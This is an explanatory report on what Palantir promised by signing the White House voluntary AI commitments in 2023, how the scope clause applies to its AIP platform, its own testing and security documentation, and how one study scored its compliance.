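# Palantir and the White House Voluntary AI Commitments of September 2023

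## What Palantir signed and what the text asks of it

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells data software to governments and businesses. It began in 2003 with tools for US intelligence analysts working on counterterrorism, and later took on commercial customers. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors, lists four main platforms. Gotham serves defence and intelligence work. Foundry pulls an organisation's data together so that staff can analyse and act on it. Apollo delivers updates to the other software. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, which Palantir launched in 2023, connects a customer's data and operations to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The filing describes these models as "third-party-provided", meaning that other companies train them.

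On 12 September 2023 Palantir and seven other companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments, eight promises about safety testing, security and public trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same promises, in slightly different words, on 21 July. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024. The promises mostly concern companies that train large AI models. Palantir mainly runs models that others have trained, so it is not obvious how much it promised.

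### The signing

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients hosted the September signers: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. In a fact sheet that day, the White House called the promises a bridge to government action and said it was preparing an executive order on AI.

Akash Jain, president of Palantir's US government business, attended the meeting. FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* has the fullest version of Jain's statement. Jain applauded the administration and described talks between industry and policymakers as the groundwork for "enacting safeguards without stopping AI development". Jain added that the commitments would advance AI governance, and that open competition and America's lead in technology both depend on that governance. The statement does not mention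 AIP or any particular promise.

Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House* called the agreements vague and "relatively shallow" and complained that they left out the data companies use to train their models. It singled out Palantir for its work with US immigration enforcement, for software that critics link to racist predictive policing, and for battlefield targeting in Ukraine. Palantir sent Gizmodo part of Jain's statement but did not answer its questions about military and government AI contracts.

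Gizmodo objected to what Palantir's customers do with its software, but the commitments Palantir signed deal mainly with how companies test, protect and describe AI. They don't rule out any customer or use, so a company could keep all eight promises and still sell targeting software.

### The eight promises

Palantir signed the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The document is short, and its promises are grouped under safety, security and trust.

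Red-teaming comes first. It means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Signers commit to a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime that draws on independent experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They are to give significant attention to five areas:

- whether a system makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build
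- whether it can find and exploit security holes in software
- what happens when it uses tools and interacts with other systems, including physical ones
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Companies also promise to support research on AI safety and to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports.

The other safety promise is to share information. Each signer agrees to join or set up a forum for developing common standards, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

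Under security, companies promise to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Signers agree to treat unreleased weights "for models in scope" as core intellectual property. That means giving access only to staff whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights securely. Signers also promise to reward outsiders who responsibly report flaws, either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for such reports.

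The trust heading covers four promises, of which public reporting is the most detailed. For "all new significant model public releases within scope", companies will publish the safety evaluations they ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Companies also promise to add watermarks or similar labels to AI-generated audio and images.

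The last two promises are much looser. Signers commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. They also agree to support education about AI and AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and singled out the wording on safety teams, privacy and children as especially vague. They asked what would count as protecting children well enough, which the text does not define.

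### What changed between July and September

The July signers agreed to an earlier version, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Six of the eight promises are identical in both versions. The White House changed the introduction, the scope clause (the sentence that defines which models the model-specific promises cover) and the two safety promises.

| Passage | July text | September text |
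|---|---|---|
| Subject of the commitments | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Models in scope | Those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and others as examples | Those more powerful than the signer's own "current most advanced model" |
| Roles | No such sentence | AI actors have "different responsibilities depending on their roles" |
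| Red-teaming areas | All five | The same five, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Limits on red-teaming and information sharing | None stated | "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |

The September text focuses on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Much of what Palantir sells falls outside that focus. Gotham and Foundry integrate and analyse data, and Palantir built businesses on both before it had a generative product. The reference to foundation models only describes the purpose of the commitments, so it does not exclude older software outright. Still, it would be hard to argue from the text that Palantir promised anything about a Gotham deployment with no generative model.

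The scope clause matters most. The July commitments applied only to models stronger than any then on the market, as the law firm Proskauer pointed out at the time. If Cohere had signed that version, it could have released any number of models without having to red-team them, as long as none beat GPT-4. Under the September wording, a new Cohere model is covered as soon as it beats Cohere's previous best, so the revised clause is stricter for developers behind the frontier. For Palantir, the revision replaces a threshold that anyone could look up with one that may not exist, because a company that has produced no model has no most advanced model to beat.

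The sentence on roles helps any company that sits between a model's developer and its users. Palantir can say that testing the model is the developer's job and that its own job is controlling access to data and tools. That division is reasonable, but the text recognises only that responsibilities differ and does not list who has which. Palantir's chief executive made a similar argument three months later in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Karp, 2023), telling senators that "no single standard can credibly account for all contexts" and asking for sector-specific rules.

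The words "use case" can make the promise less or more demanding for a government contractor, depending on what its software does. A company that uses a language model to schedule hospital staff could reasonably skip the tests on weapons design, but a company whose software helps soldiers plan and carry out missions could not so easily skip the tests on tool use and control of physical systems.

The reference to contracts gives a contractor the most discretion. Defence and intelligence agencies often restrict what a supplier may disclose about a system and who may examine it. The July text has no exception for such terms, but under the September text Palantir could cite a customer's contract as a reason not to share a finding or admit outside testers. Outsiders could rarely check this, since they cannot read the contract.

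The red-teaming promise is clumsily drafted. Its contract exception appears in the sentence where companies "understand" that testing is essential, but not in the sentence where they commit to do it. A strict reader could conclude that the exception excuses no company from red-teaming, but it was probably meant to apply to that commitment too.

The fact sheet included none of these qualifications and did not mention the scope clause. In it, the White House told the public that the eight companies would carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems" before releasing them. Someone who read only the fact sheet would assume that Palantir had promised to test AIP, with outside experts, before each release.

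### Three readings of the scope clause

The simplest reading is that Palantir makes no foundation model, so its promises about models have nothing to apply to. Wang and colleagues come close to this view, giving the promise on weights as an example of a poor fit for "companies that (largely) do not develop models". The operative sentences support this reading. Companies commit to red-teaming and reports for public releases of models within scope, and to protecting the unreleased weights of models within scope. If Palantir has no such model, none of these duties applies to it. It would still be expected to join a forum, support safety research, advance privacy, and help students and workers learn about AI, because those promises do not depend on having a model.

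The premise was better supported in 2023 than it is now. When Palantir demonstrated AIP in April 2023, it showed Google's FLAN-T5, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and Databricks' Dolly, according to the article *Integrated AI*. Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, the company's current list of models in AIP, still consists overwhelmingly of other firms' products. Most models in its "Palantir-hosted" category are open models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI, but the category also includes a model called Schematic 7B, and the list does not identify who trained it.

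Palantir has also moved into customising models. In June 2026 it announced an "intelligent engine" for running Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in environments the customer controls. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir will use Nemotron to build custom models for the US government. On 2 November 2026 Karp said AIP comes with "fine-tuned open-weight models", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

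Taken literally, the clause covers only some of the generative models that Palantir trains. A first model would presumably count, since there is no earlier one for it to beat, but a later model would count only if it were Palantir's best yet, so a small, cheap one would not. The text also doesn't define "produced", which leaves it unclear whether a fine-tuned Nemotron is "produced by" Palantir or is still NVIDIA's model.

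Even if the model is Palantir's, most of the obligation would not apply, because the promises on red-teaming and reporting cover only public releases. The Nemotron models are meant for government agencies, which can run them on their own machines without a connection to outside networks, and handing a model to one agency is hardly a public release. The promise on weights has no such condition and covers weights that a company has not released. But under that promise, the signer guards the weights as its own core intellectual property, and according to NVIDIA, the agencies keep full ownership of the resulting models, including the weights. Palantir would be guarding the agencies' property, which is sensible but not quite what the promise describes.

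The remaining reading does not depend on who makes the model. The scope clause restricts commitments only where they "mention particular models". Several commitments also mention systems, and AIP is an AI system. The red-teaming promise opens with a commitment to test "models or systems", and the reporting promise opens with "model or system capabilities". These opening lines are worded as promises, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as titles.

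The detailed sentences underneath are narrower. The red-teaming duty applies to new models, and the reporting duty applies to "model public releases". Specific wording normally controls general wording, and on that basis neither duty covers AIP. The bug bounty sentence, however, applies to systems. Under it, companies either offer bounties "for systems within scope" or include "AI systems" in an existing bounty programme. The scope clause defines which models are in scope but not which systems, so Palantir would struggle to explain why AIP is not an in-scope system.

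A quirk in the drafting also supports this reading. The clause covers models more powerful than the signer's own best, without requiring that the signer made them. Taken literally, it covers GPT-6.2 in Palantir's case, because GPT-6.2 is surely more powerful than anything Palantir has produced. Probably no one intended this. Adobe and Salesforce would have to repeat OpenAI's safety tests, and treating the weights as the signer's own intellectual property would make no sense.

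The detailed promises on red-teaming, model weights and public reporting require little of Palantir until it publicly releases a model of its own. The bug bounty promise probably covers AIP. The general promises on research, privacy and education apply to Palantir whatever it builds, but they are also the easiest for a company to say it has kept.

### A worked case: GPT-6.2 Astra in AIP

Palantir announced on 24 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is available in AIP (*Announcements*, 2026). Eligible commercial customers can access it directly from OpenAI or through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

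OpenAI trained Astra and released it to the public, so the model-specific duties fall on OpenAI. It must red-team Astra, publish a report on the model's limits and safety tests, and protect the weights. However, whether these duties apply depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier" in the July text, which OpenAI signed. If the phrase means the frontier of July 2023, Astra is clearly in scope. If the frontier moves with the industry, OpenAI has these duties only when a new model outperforms everything its rivals have released by then.

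Palantir offers Astra through AIP, which sends requests to a model that another company hosts. Palantir therefore has no weights to guard, and it has released no new model. It provides the connection between the model and the customer's systems. Through AIP, a customer can give Astra access to company records and let it take actions in other software, which is where the risks of "system interaction and tool use" on the red-teaming list arise in practice. OpenAI can test how Astra handles tools in general, but not how it works within a particular customer's supply chain or hospital, which OpenAI never sees. Palantir is much better placed to test this, but the operative sentence does not require it to, because connecting an existing model to new data is not a release of a new model. The sentence on roles suggests that somebody should take responsibility for this connection but does not specify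 who.

Palantir's clearest duty in this case is therefore the bounty, which should give outsiders who find a way to make Astra misbehave inside AIP a place to report it and a reason to do so. Separately, in *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir says it secures technical and contractual guarantees that the firms hosting outside models will neither keep customers' data nor train on it. Those guarantees protect customers' privacy, but they are no substitute for testing what the combined system does. The customer did not sign the commitments and has no duties under them.

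Palantir also offers AIP customers xAI's Grok and several Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi. None of their developers signed the commitments, so none has promised the White House to red-team these models, and Palantir's own promise does not clearly cover them.

### Legal force

Neither text penalises a company that breaks its word. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for not creating a way to monitor what companies did or inform the public about it. In the first week, the privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement gave no method for holding companies accountable.

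The commitments might still be enforceable through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a public promise that a company does not keep can be deceptive. The law firm Kelley Drye made this argument four days after the July signing, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data protection schemes such as Privacy Shield. It also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful hedging does not always protect a company. Kelley Drye conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Courts have therefore tested the theory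 less than the number of cases suggests.

The FTC has warned firms that sell access to AI models that they must honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

This argument is harder to apply to Palantir than to OpenAI, because it rests on what ordinary consumers understand and Palantir sells to agencies and large companies. That may not rule out a case, since the FTC's recent action against a company called Air AI concerned claims made to entrepreneurs and small businesses. A bigger difficulty is finding a false statement. Jain said that Palantir had made a set of commitments, which was true. The sweeping line about testing all AI systems before release came from the White House. If the FTC pointed to a missing red-team report, Palantir could answer that it had no model in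 scope. A case would be much easier to bring if Palantir had falsely told customers that it complied with a specific promise.

The agency's priorities have also shifted. DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC has backed away from treating AI tools as unlawful merely because someone might misuse them. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on those grounds. It still pursues companies that make false claims about what their AI products can do. In principle, a deception claim over the commitments would fit that narrower programme. State consumer protection laws offer a similar route.

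The commitments have no end date. In a sentence that appears in both texts, companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" take effect. The sentence does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count, how much of the eight commitments a law must cover, or who decides, and it includes no procedure for withdrawing. Under this wording, a change of president does not end the commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in place after the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI.

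## What Palantir's own documents say about testing, security and transparency

Salesforce, which signed the commitments alongside Palantir, published an account of what it had done a year later, *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024). Anthropic has published one too. Palantir does not appear to have done so. A web search turns up none, and Palantir doesn't mention the commitments in its AIP pages on security and governance. Karp did not mention them in his statement to the Senate twelve weeks after the signing.

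The September text does not ask for a report on the commitments as a whole, so Palantir broke no promise by not publishing one. Without one, anyone checking on Palantir has to rely on documents it wrote for customers, investors and officials. These are decent evidence of what the software can do, since customers would notice a missing feature, but they rarely show whether a particular test took place and are poor evidence of why Palantir built something. Gaps in them prove little, because a company with defence and intelligence customers may do work it cannot publish.

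Much of the AIP documentation is on undated web pages that Palantir can edit at any time. These pages describe the product as of August 2026, so they can't show which features existed in September 2023.

### Testing

The fullest description of testing is in Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, one of those undated pages. Nearly all of that description concerns tools for customers. Customers can use AIP Evals to run an AI application against test cases and vary the inputs to see how the output changes. Another tool compares a model's performance across demographic groups, which can expose a bias that the overall average hides. A debug view shows how a language model reasoned and which tools it called. Customers can also stage a release, monitor it in use and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

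These tools relate to bias and the effects of a system's tool use, two of the five areas on the White House's red-teaming list. A customer could write test cases about weapons or hacking, but the page gives no examples of these. It also doesn't describe any red-teaming of AIP by Palantir.

Palantir's *[Guide] Writing Effective Evals*, a post on the company's developer forum, gives a better idea of what its engineers do in practice. The post is undated, but in one example the engineers switch to an OpenAI search model released in January 2024, so Palantir wrote it after the signing. In another example, they test a function that summarises text by checking the summary's length, looking for required keywords and asking a second language model whether the summary is faithful to the source. They make the second model quote the source so that they can check its verdict. The guide recommends starting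 with a few pass/fail checks. It also says that some failures are normal and that the acceptable number depends on how much risk the customer will tolerate.

This is quality control, and it probably matters more to most customers than tests for self-copying models, since a hospital is far more likely to suffer from a wrong summary. But in all the examples, the user wants the system to work. The guide has no test of the kind a red-teamer would try, such as hiding instructions in a document to see whether the model follows them when it writes the summary.

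According to Palantir's annual report for 2025, its research and development staff are responsible for testing and validating its platforms. Its terms of service entitle customers to request a letter confirming a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. Penetration testing is the closest thing to red-teaming in these documents. Neither the report nor the terms specify whether such tests include attempts to manipulate the language models in AIP, so they don't establish that Palantir has red-teamed its AI.

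### Security

Board Cybersecurity's *Palantir Technologies Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024) reproduces Palantir's description of its corporate security to investors in February 2024, five months after the signing. A chief information security officer runs the security programme and briefs the board. Palantir's staff and outside assessors regularly review its systems, partly to keep certifications such as FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services. The security team includes people who have dealt with threats from insiders and foreign states.

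The passage does not mention AI or model weights. Crediting it to the commitments would be a mistake anyway, because US securities regulators had just begun to require a cybersecurity section from listed companies.

Palantir's standard contract comes closer to the promise on weights. Under a version dated 29 January 2026 on the UK government's procurement marketplace, any model that a customer creates in Palantir's software counts as the customer's data. Palantir must keep that data confidential and share it only with people who need it for their work. The weights of a model that a customer fine-tuned in AIP should fall under this definition. The customer can enforce these terms, but the White House has no clear way to enforce the voluntary commitments.

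Palantir's annual report also describes access permissions in AIP that depend on a person's role and purpose and can expire after a set time. Administrators can keep requests to a model within a chosen country or region. According to Palantir, staff at the outside firms that host models cannot see customers' prompts or the answers. These controls protect customers' information but have little to do with protecting the models themselves, most of which are on other companies' servers.

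The bug bounty is the detailed promise that most clearly applies to AIP, but neither the contract, the cybersecurity passage nor the AIP security page mentions one. Companies usually publish bounty rules separately, so this doesn't show that Palantir has no programme or that any programme it has excludes AI.

A bounty programme would matter because Palantir's contract restricts security testing by customers. They may not run penetration tests without Palantir's authorisation, scan its software or get around its security measures. A customer's engineer who suspected that an AIP agent could leak data might breach the contract just by testing for the leak. Such clauses are common in business software contracts, and a bounty programme normally gives researchers permission to test.

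### Limits and prohibited uses

The reporting promise covers a model's limitations and the uses for which it is suitable or unsuitable. Palantir publishes much more about AIP's features than about where it fails. On the governance page, Palantir advises customers to work out what their own system can do and what they should allow it to do. It also advises them not to "solve problems that should not be solved", but doesn't name any such problems.

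In its 2023 *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy Request for Information*, Palantir argued for a more demanding standard, that every model in an AI system should come with documentation on its training, intended use and known limits. The response is undated, but the office, which advises the White House on science, stopped taking comments that July, so Palantir must have written it before signing the commitments. Palantir's own list of supported models falls short of this standard for at least Schematic 7B, whose developer it does not identify.

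The response also sets out principles for responsible AI, which Palantir had already submitted to the FTC. Under one of them, "Scoped", makers of general-purpose AI should clearly state its problematic uses and take steps to limit them. The current governance page has most of the same principles, often under identical headings. The page refers to eight principles but describes only seven, leaving out "Scoped". The omission may be an editing slip, but "Scoped" is the principle closest to what the White House wanted companies to report.

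The contract's main text bans illegal use, fraud and spam, but no specific use of AI. It leaves other prohibited uses to a separate list and the rules for AIP to an addendum. Palantir provides the software "as-is" and accepts no responsibility for what customers do with it or conclude from it, and no liability for third-party services. In most cases it caps its total liability at a year's fees or $100,000, whichever is greater.

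Palantir presents AIP in its governance documentation as software that makes AI trustworthy enough for critical decisions, but its contract leaves the customer with most of the risk if such a decision goes wrong. This is normal for enterprise software and does not contradict the commitments, but it makes the lack of published limitations more important.

Palantir tells investors that some decisions are too complex or significant to automate, even with a person involved, and that it turns down work it cannot do ethically. It gives no example with the second claim, so an outsider cannot tell how often it refuses work or what kinds of work it refuses.

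### Adapting models

Palantir said in its latest annual report, filed in February 2026, that much of its research went into running software and models "at the edge", including in places with no network connection. The Nemotron product that followed in June fits that description, since NVIDIA presents it as combining Nemotron with AIP, Foundry and Apollo on machines with no link to outside networks.

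According to Palantir's security page, customers can already use AIP to retrain their own private models and then audit how those models perform. Palantir itself will adapt the government's Nemotron models. These documents don't show Palantir training a foundation model from scratch, with the possible exception of Schematic 7B.

The change makes testing more important. Further training alters how a model behaves, so NVIDIA's tests of the original Nemotron are not reliable evidence about a version that Palantir later adapts. Palantir's engineers and the agency receiving that version are the first people able to test it. Cutting the machines off from other networks prevents some kinds of harm but also makes it hard for independent testers to examine the model. Palantir's evaluation tools could help, but according to the governance page, customers decide which tests to run.

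### Sharing information with the government

Palantir's clearest action on information sharing was to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST convened in February 2024. The group brought together companies, universities and others to work on AI testing and standards, and members had to sign a research agreement with NIST. Membership alone met the central part of the promise to share information.

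Palantir's contribution is much harder to determine. In March 2025, the company sent the government detailed recommendations on AI testing that mentioned neither the institute nor the consortium. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The commitment sets no minimum length of membership or level of activity, so a company could join, do very little and still claim to have kept its promise.

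Palantir also sent NIST a comment on 2 February 2024, when the agency was asking how to carry out its duties under Biden's executive order on AI. This is weaker evidence of sharing information, because a comment can consist entirely of policy advice. It was also unremarkable, since NIST's list has about 240 submissions, including one from every September signer except Cohere.

### Policy positions before and after the signing

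Palantir's main policy statements can be compared more directly because most have a date. Palantir (2025) returned to several themes from 2023 in its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

| Subject | Response to the science office, before the signing | Karp's Senate statement, December 2023 | AI Action Plan submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Rules for each sector, with a few general principles | Rules for each sector and more military AI | Faster government purchasing and approval of AI |
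| Testing | In real use, with monitoring and audit logs | In realistic scenarios and real operations | By trained government teams, before general release and during use |
| Spending target | None | 1% of the defence budget | 1% of every agency's budget |

Signing the commitments seems to have barely changed what Palantir told the government that year. Karp's statement repeats parts of the earlier response nearly word for word, including passages on how AI could improve older weapons systems and help armies comply with the laws of war. Karp also argued that the United States could not pause AI development because its adversaries would not. He called for human oversight of military AI and for AI's share of the defence budget to rise from about 0.2% to 1%, or $8.42 billion.

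Both 2023 documents recommend an approach that Palantir calls "field-to-learn", which means giving AI to its real users early, in carefully designed experiments, and improving it as problems emerge. Karp wrote that realistic exposure was the only way to make defence AI effective and responsible. He has a point about reliability, since a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens in a military operation. But the commitments emphasise testing before release, and for good reason. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its developer needs to know before anyone uses it.

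By 2025 Palantir's position on testing was somewhat closer to the White House's. It asked the government to set up dedicated capacity to test an AI system's performance before general release and monitor it afterwards. It also wanted small teams of government experts who could evaluate vendors' products. Its main argument was that agencies lacked clear rules for approving AI, which delayed projects. The tests it proposed would check whether a system works well enough to use, and it did not mention the White House's list of dangerous capabilities.

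Palantir also put less emphasis on discrimination in 2025 than in 2023. In 2023 it wrote a long answer on the subject, recommending that developers compare outcomes across groups and explain their choice of fairness measure, since no system can satisfy every measure at once. Its 2025 recommendations on testing and data governance cover performance, privacy and security but leave out bias. The science office had asked about discrimination directly, which explains some of the difference. Palantir still offers tools for detecting bias, so the change in its advice to officials does not mean that it changed the product.

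Much of what Palantir recommends would also help it sell software. In 2025 it urged agencies to require access controls, data deletion and records of where data came from, all of which its platforms provide. It also wanted agencies to prefer commercial products over custom-built ones. The advice may still be right, but these submissions are weak evidence that Palantir would commit to safety measures that hurt its business.

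Most recently, in August 2026, Palantir asked the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, to withdraw a draft rule on purchasing language models. The rule would bind Palantir as a supplier. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026), 79 organisations and individuals commented on the draft. Some wanted GSA to keep the rule's "unbiased AI principles" but add objective measures of compliance. Palantir's opposition is consistent with its long-standing preference for rules by sector, since GSA buys for agencies with very different work. Still, in 2023 Palantir had told the science office that federal rules could make AI accountability easier to enforce.

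## How researchers scored Palantir against the commitments

The study by Wang and colleagues appears to be the only one that has scored Palantir on the commitments. Palantir scored 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points. The average for all 16 signatories was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

Seven of Palantir's 11 points are questionable. Four came from a commitment that didn't apply to the company, and the paper is inconsistent about the other three.

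### How the scoring worked

The White House text doesn't define when a company has done enough to keep a promise, so the researchers turned 30 excerpts from it into yes-or-no tests, which they call indicators. A company gets a point on an indicator if its public documents show that it did what the excerpt describes. It gets zero if the documents fall short or the researchers found none.

Each indicator counts equally, but some commitments have more indicators than others. Public reporting has seven and bug bounties have two, so reporting affects the total more than three times as much. If all eight commitments counted equally, Palantir would score 31%, compared with an average of 48%.

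The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024, more than 15 months after Palantir signed. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They searched by hand first, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything a company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They then read the pages it returned. In scoring Palantir, they cited nine company documents and NIST's list of consortium members.

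Two of the four authors independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which seems generous. About half of the final marks were passes, and two people marking at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. All four authors discussed the other 117 marks, an average of seven per company. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

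For indicators about a particular model, the researchers judged each company's flagship model. They allowed a system to stand in for a model at companies that generally don't build models, so they judged Palantir on AIP. This was sensible, but it means that readers can learn little about Gotham or Foundry from Palantir's score.

### Palantir's marks

The table shows the marks behind Palantir's published score of 11.

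| Commitment | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 0 of 2 | Nothing |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Default marks, because the promise did not apply |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | Descriptions of AIP's capabilities, suitable uses and prohibited uses |
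| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | Privacy work and a child protection partnership |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | A clean energy partnership |

The researchers found no relevant evidence that Palantir met any of the three red-teaming indicators. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce disclosed 19 internal exercises but got no point because it did not show that they covered those subjects. Scale AI tests other developers' models, but it got no point because it described no such testing of its own product. By the same reasoning, the testing tools that Palantir provides to customers would not have earned it a point.

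The zero for external red-teaming reflects a stricter standard than the commitment itself, because Palantir probably had no new model in scope. Its zero for internal red-teaming is fairer, since the excerpt used for that indicator covers systems as well as models.

Palantir's one point for information sharing was for belonging to the consortium, which earned each of the 16 companies a point. The researchers gave no further points for membership because they had no evidence that members used the consortium to share sensitive information about risks or to pass non-public information to the government.

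Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Both had agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The researchers acknowledged that Palantir deals extensively with the US government, but they found no sharing outside procurement, and Palantir does not describe its procurement contracts publicly. Their criteria required a lasting arrangement whose main purpose was AI safety, which also ruled out testimony to Congress. This is a reasonable test of cooperation on safety, but it would most likely exclude a warning from Palantir to a defence agency about a flaw in AIP, because Palantir would probably give that warning under a contract.

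The two zeros for outside reporting of flaws are the most damaging, because the bug bounty promise probably covers AIP. For the second zero, the researchers noted "No mention of AI in existing bug bounties", which suggests Palantir had a bounty programme but had not extended it to AI. They cite no page for this, so it is hard to check.

The study also scored bounties more strictly than the promise requires. Companies could either start a new bounty or extend an existing one, but the study counted each option as a separate indicator. Adobe extended a bounty and got one point out of two, although on a plain reading it had met the promise in full. Palantir got neither point, so the split did not affect its raw score.

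Excluding points given by default, Palantir earned the most points for public reporting, and these were easy to get. Every company got the point for describing its product's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All but Apple got the point for listing inappropriate uses. Palantir got it for its terms and conditions, although their main text bans no specific use of AI. It got a third point because its AIP page, which is in effect ordinary product marketing, describes many areas of use. OpenAI, the top-scoring company, missed that point because its usage policies list only what customers may not do.

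Palantir scored zero on the four indicators that cover unflattering or difficult disclosures: limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing results. On societal risks, the researchers found general ethical principles but nothing specific about the platform's risks.

The researchers gave Palantir points for societal research because of its Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineering team and its partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. They credited constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the child protection point even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Under this rule, Palantir could not lose the privacy point for its work for immigration authorities and police, even if critics object to that work.

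Palantir's most doubtful point is for helping to solve society's greatest challenges. The researchers awarded it for a partnership in which the energy company Tree Energy Solutions uses Palantir's AI software. The scoring guide distinguishes supporting research from selling services to companies that work in the public interest, and the arrangement sounds closer to a sale, so a stricter scorer could have withheld the point. The researchers were less generous about education, giving Palantir nothing for a general science and technology scholarship.

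### Points for promises that did not apply

The researchers decided that Palantir's flagship models produce no audio or images to watermark, so they gave the company all four points by default. They did the same for other companies whose flagship models produce neither, and they acknowledge that many of the passes on this commitment are vacuous.

With watermarking excluded, Palantir scores 7 out of 26 points, or 27%. The average for all 16 companies also falls, but only from 53% to about 47%. The default marks therefore helped Palantir more than they helped the typical signatory.

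The paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score on model weights. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The full version, released as a preprint, has an appendix with every mark, which gives Palantir all three points because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". The revised preprint still contains both scores.

The same three points would also explain why Wang and colleagues give the average score for model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Sixteen companies with three indicators each makes 48 possible points. Eight points is 17% of that total, and 11 is 22.9%. The researchers most likely changed their minds about Palantir's default marks and updated only some of the figures.

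The other averages also seem to include the three points. The September signers' published scores add up to 103 points out of 240, or 42.9%. The stated average of 44.6% requires 107 points. Adding Palantir's three default marks brings the total to 106, which leaves one point unexplained.

The default marks affect how Palantir compares with the other September signers. Without them, Palantir scores 11 points and ties for last place among the eight with Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI. With them, it scores 14 and comes fourth, slightly above the group's average. Comparing Palantir's 36.7% with the 44.6% average probably means comparing a score that excludes the default marks with an average that includes them.

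| How to count | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 11 of 30 | 37% |
| Published score without watermarking | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| With default marks for model weights | 14 of 30 | 47% |
| Without watermarking or model weights | 7 of 23 | 30% |

A zero for model weights suggests that Palantir failed to protect weights it may not have had, while three points credit it with protecting them. The figure in the last row avoids both problems and is the best single measure of what Palantir showed it had done. It can't be compared directly with the other companies' published scores, because many of those include default marks.

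### What a zero means

For 11 of Palantir's zeros, the appendix records only that the researchers found no relevant evidence. They accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it, and that only the public reporting commitment required publication. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and often say they support transparency.

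That justifies the study as a measure of disclosure, but missing documents don't prove that a company broke its promises. Readers could easily mistake one for the other because the paper's title frames the study as a test of whether companies "make good" on the commitments. The researchers may also have missed some documents. They reviewed hundreds but warn that companies often remove pages or bury them deep in their websites.

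Palantir has a stronger case for secrecy than most signatories. The researchers accept that fully describing the security measures for model weights could weaken those measures, and that companies sometimes lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government. But they argue that most companies could publish more without harming their security, finances or reputation. They point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on model weights.

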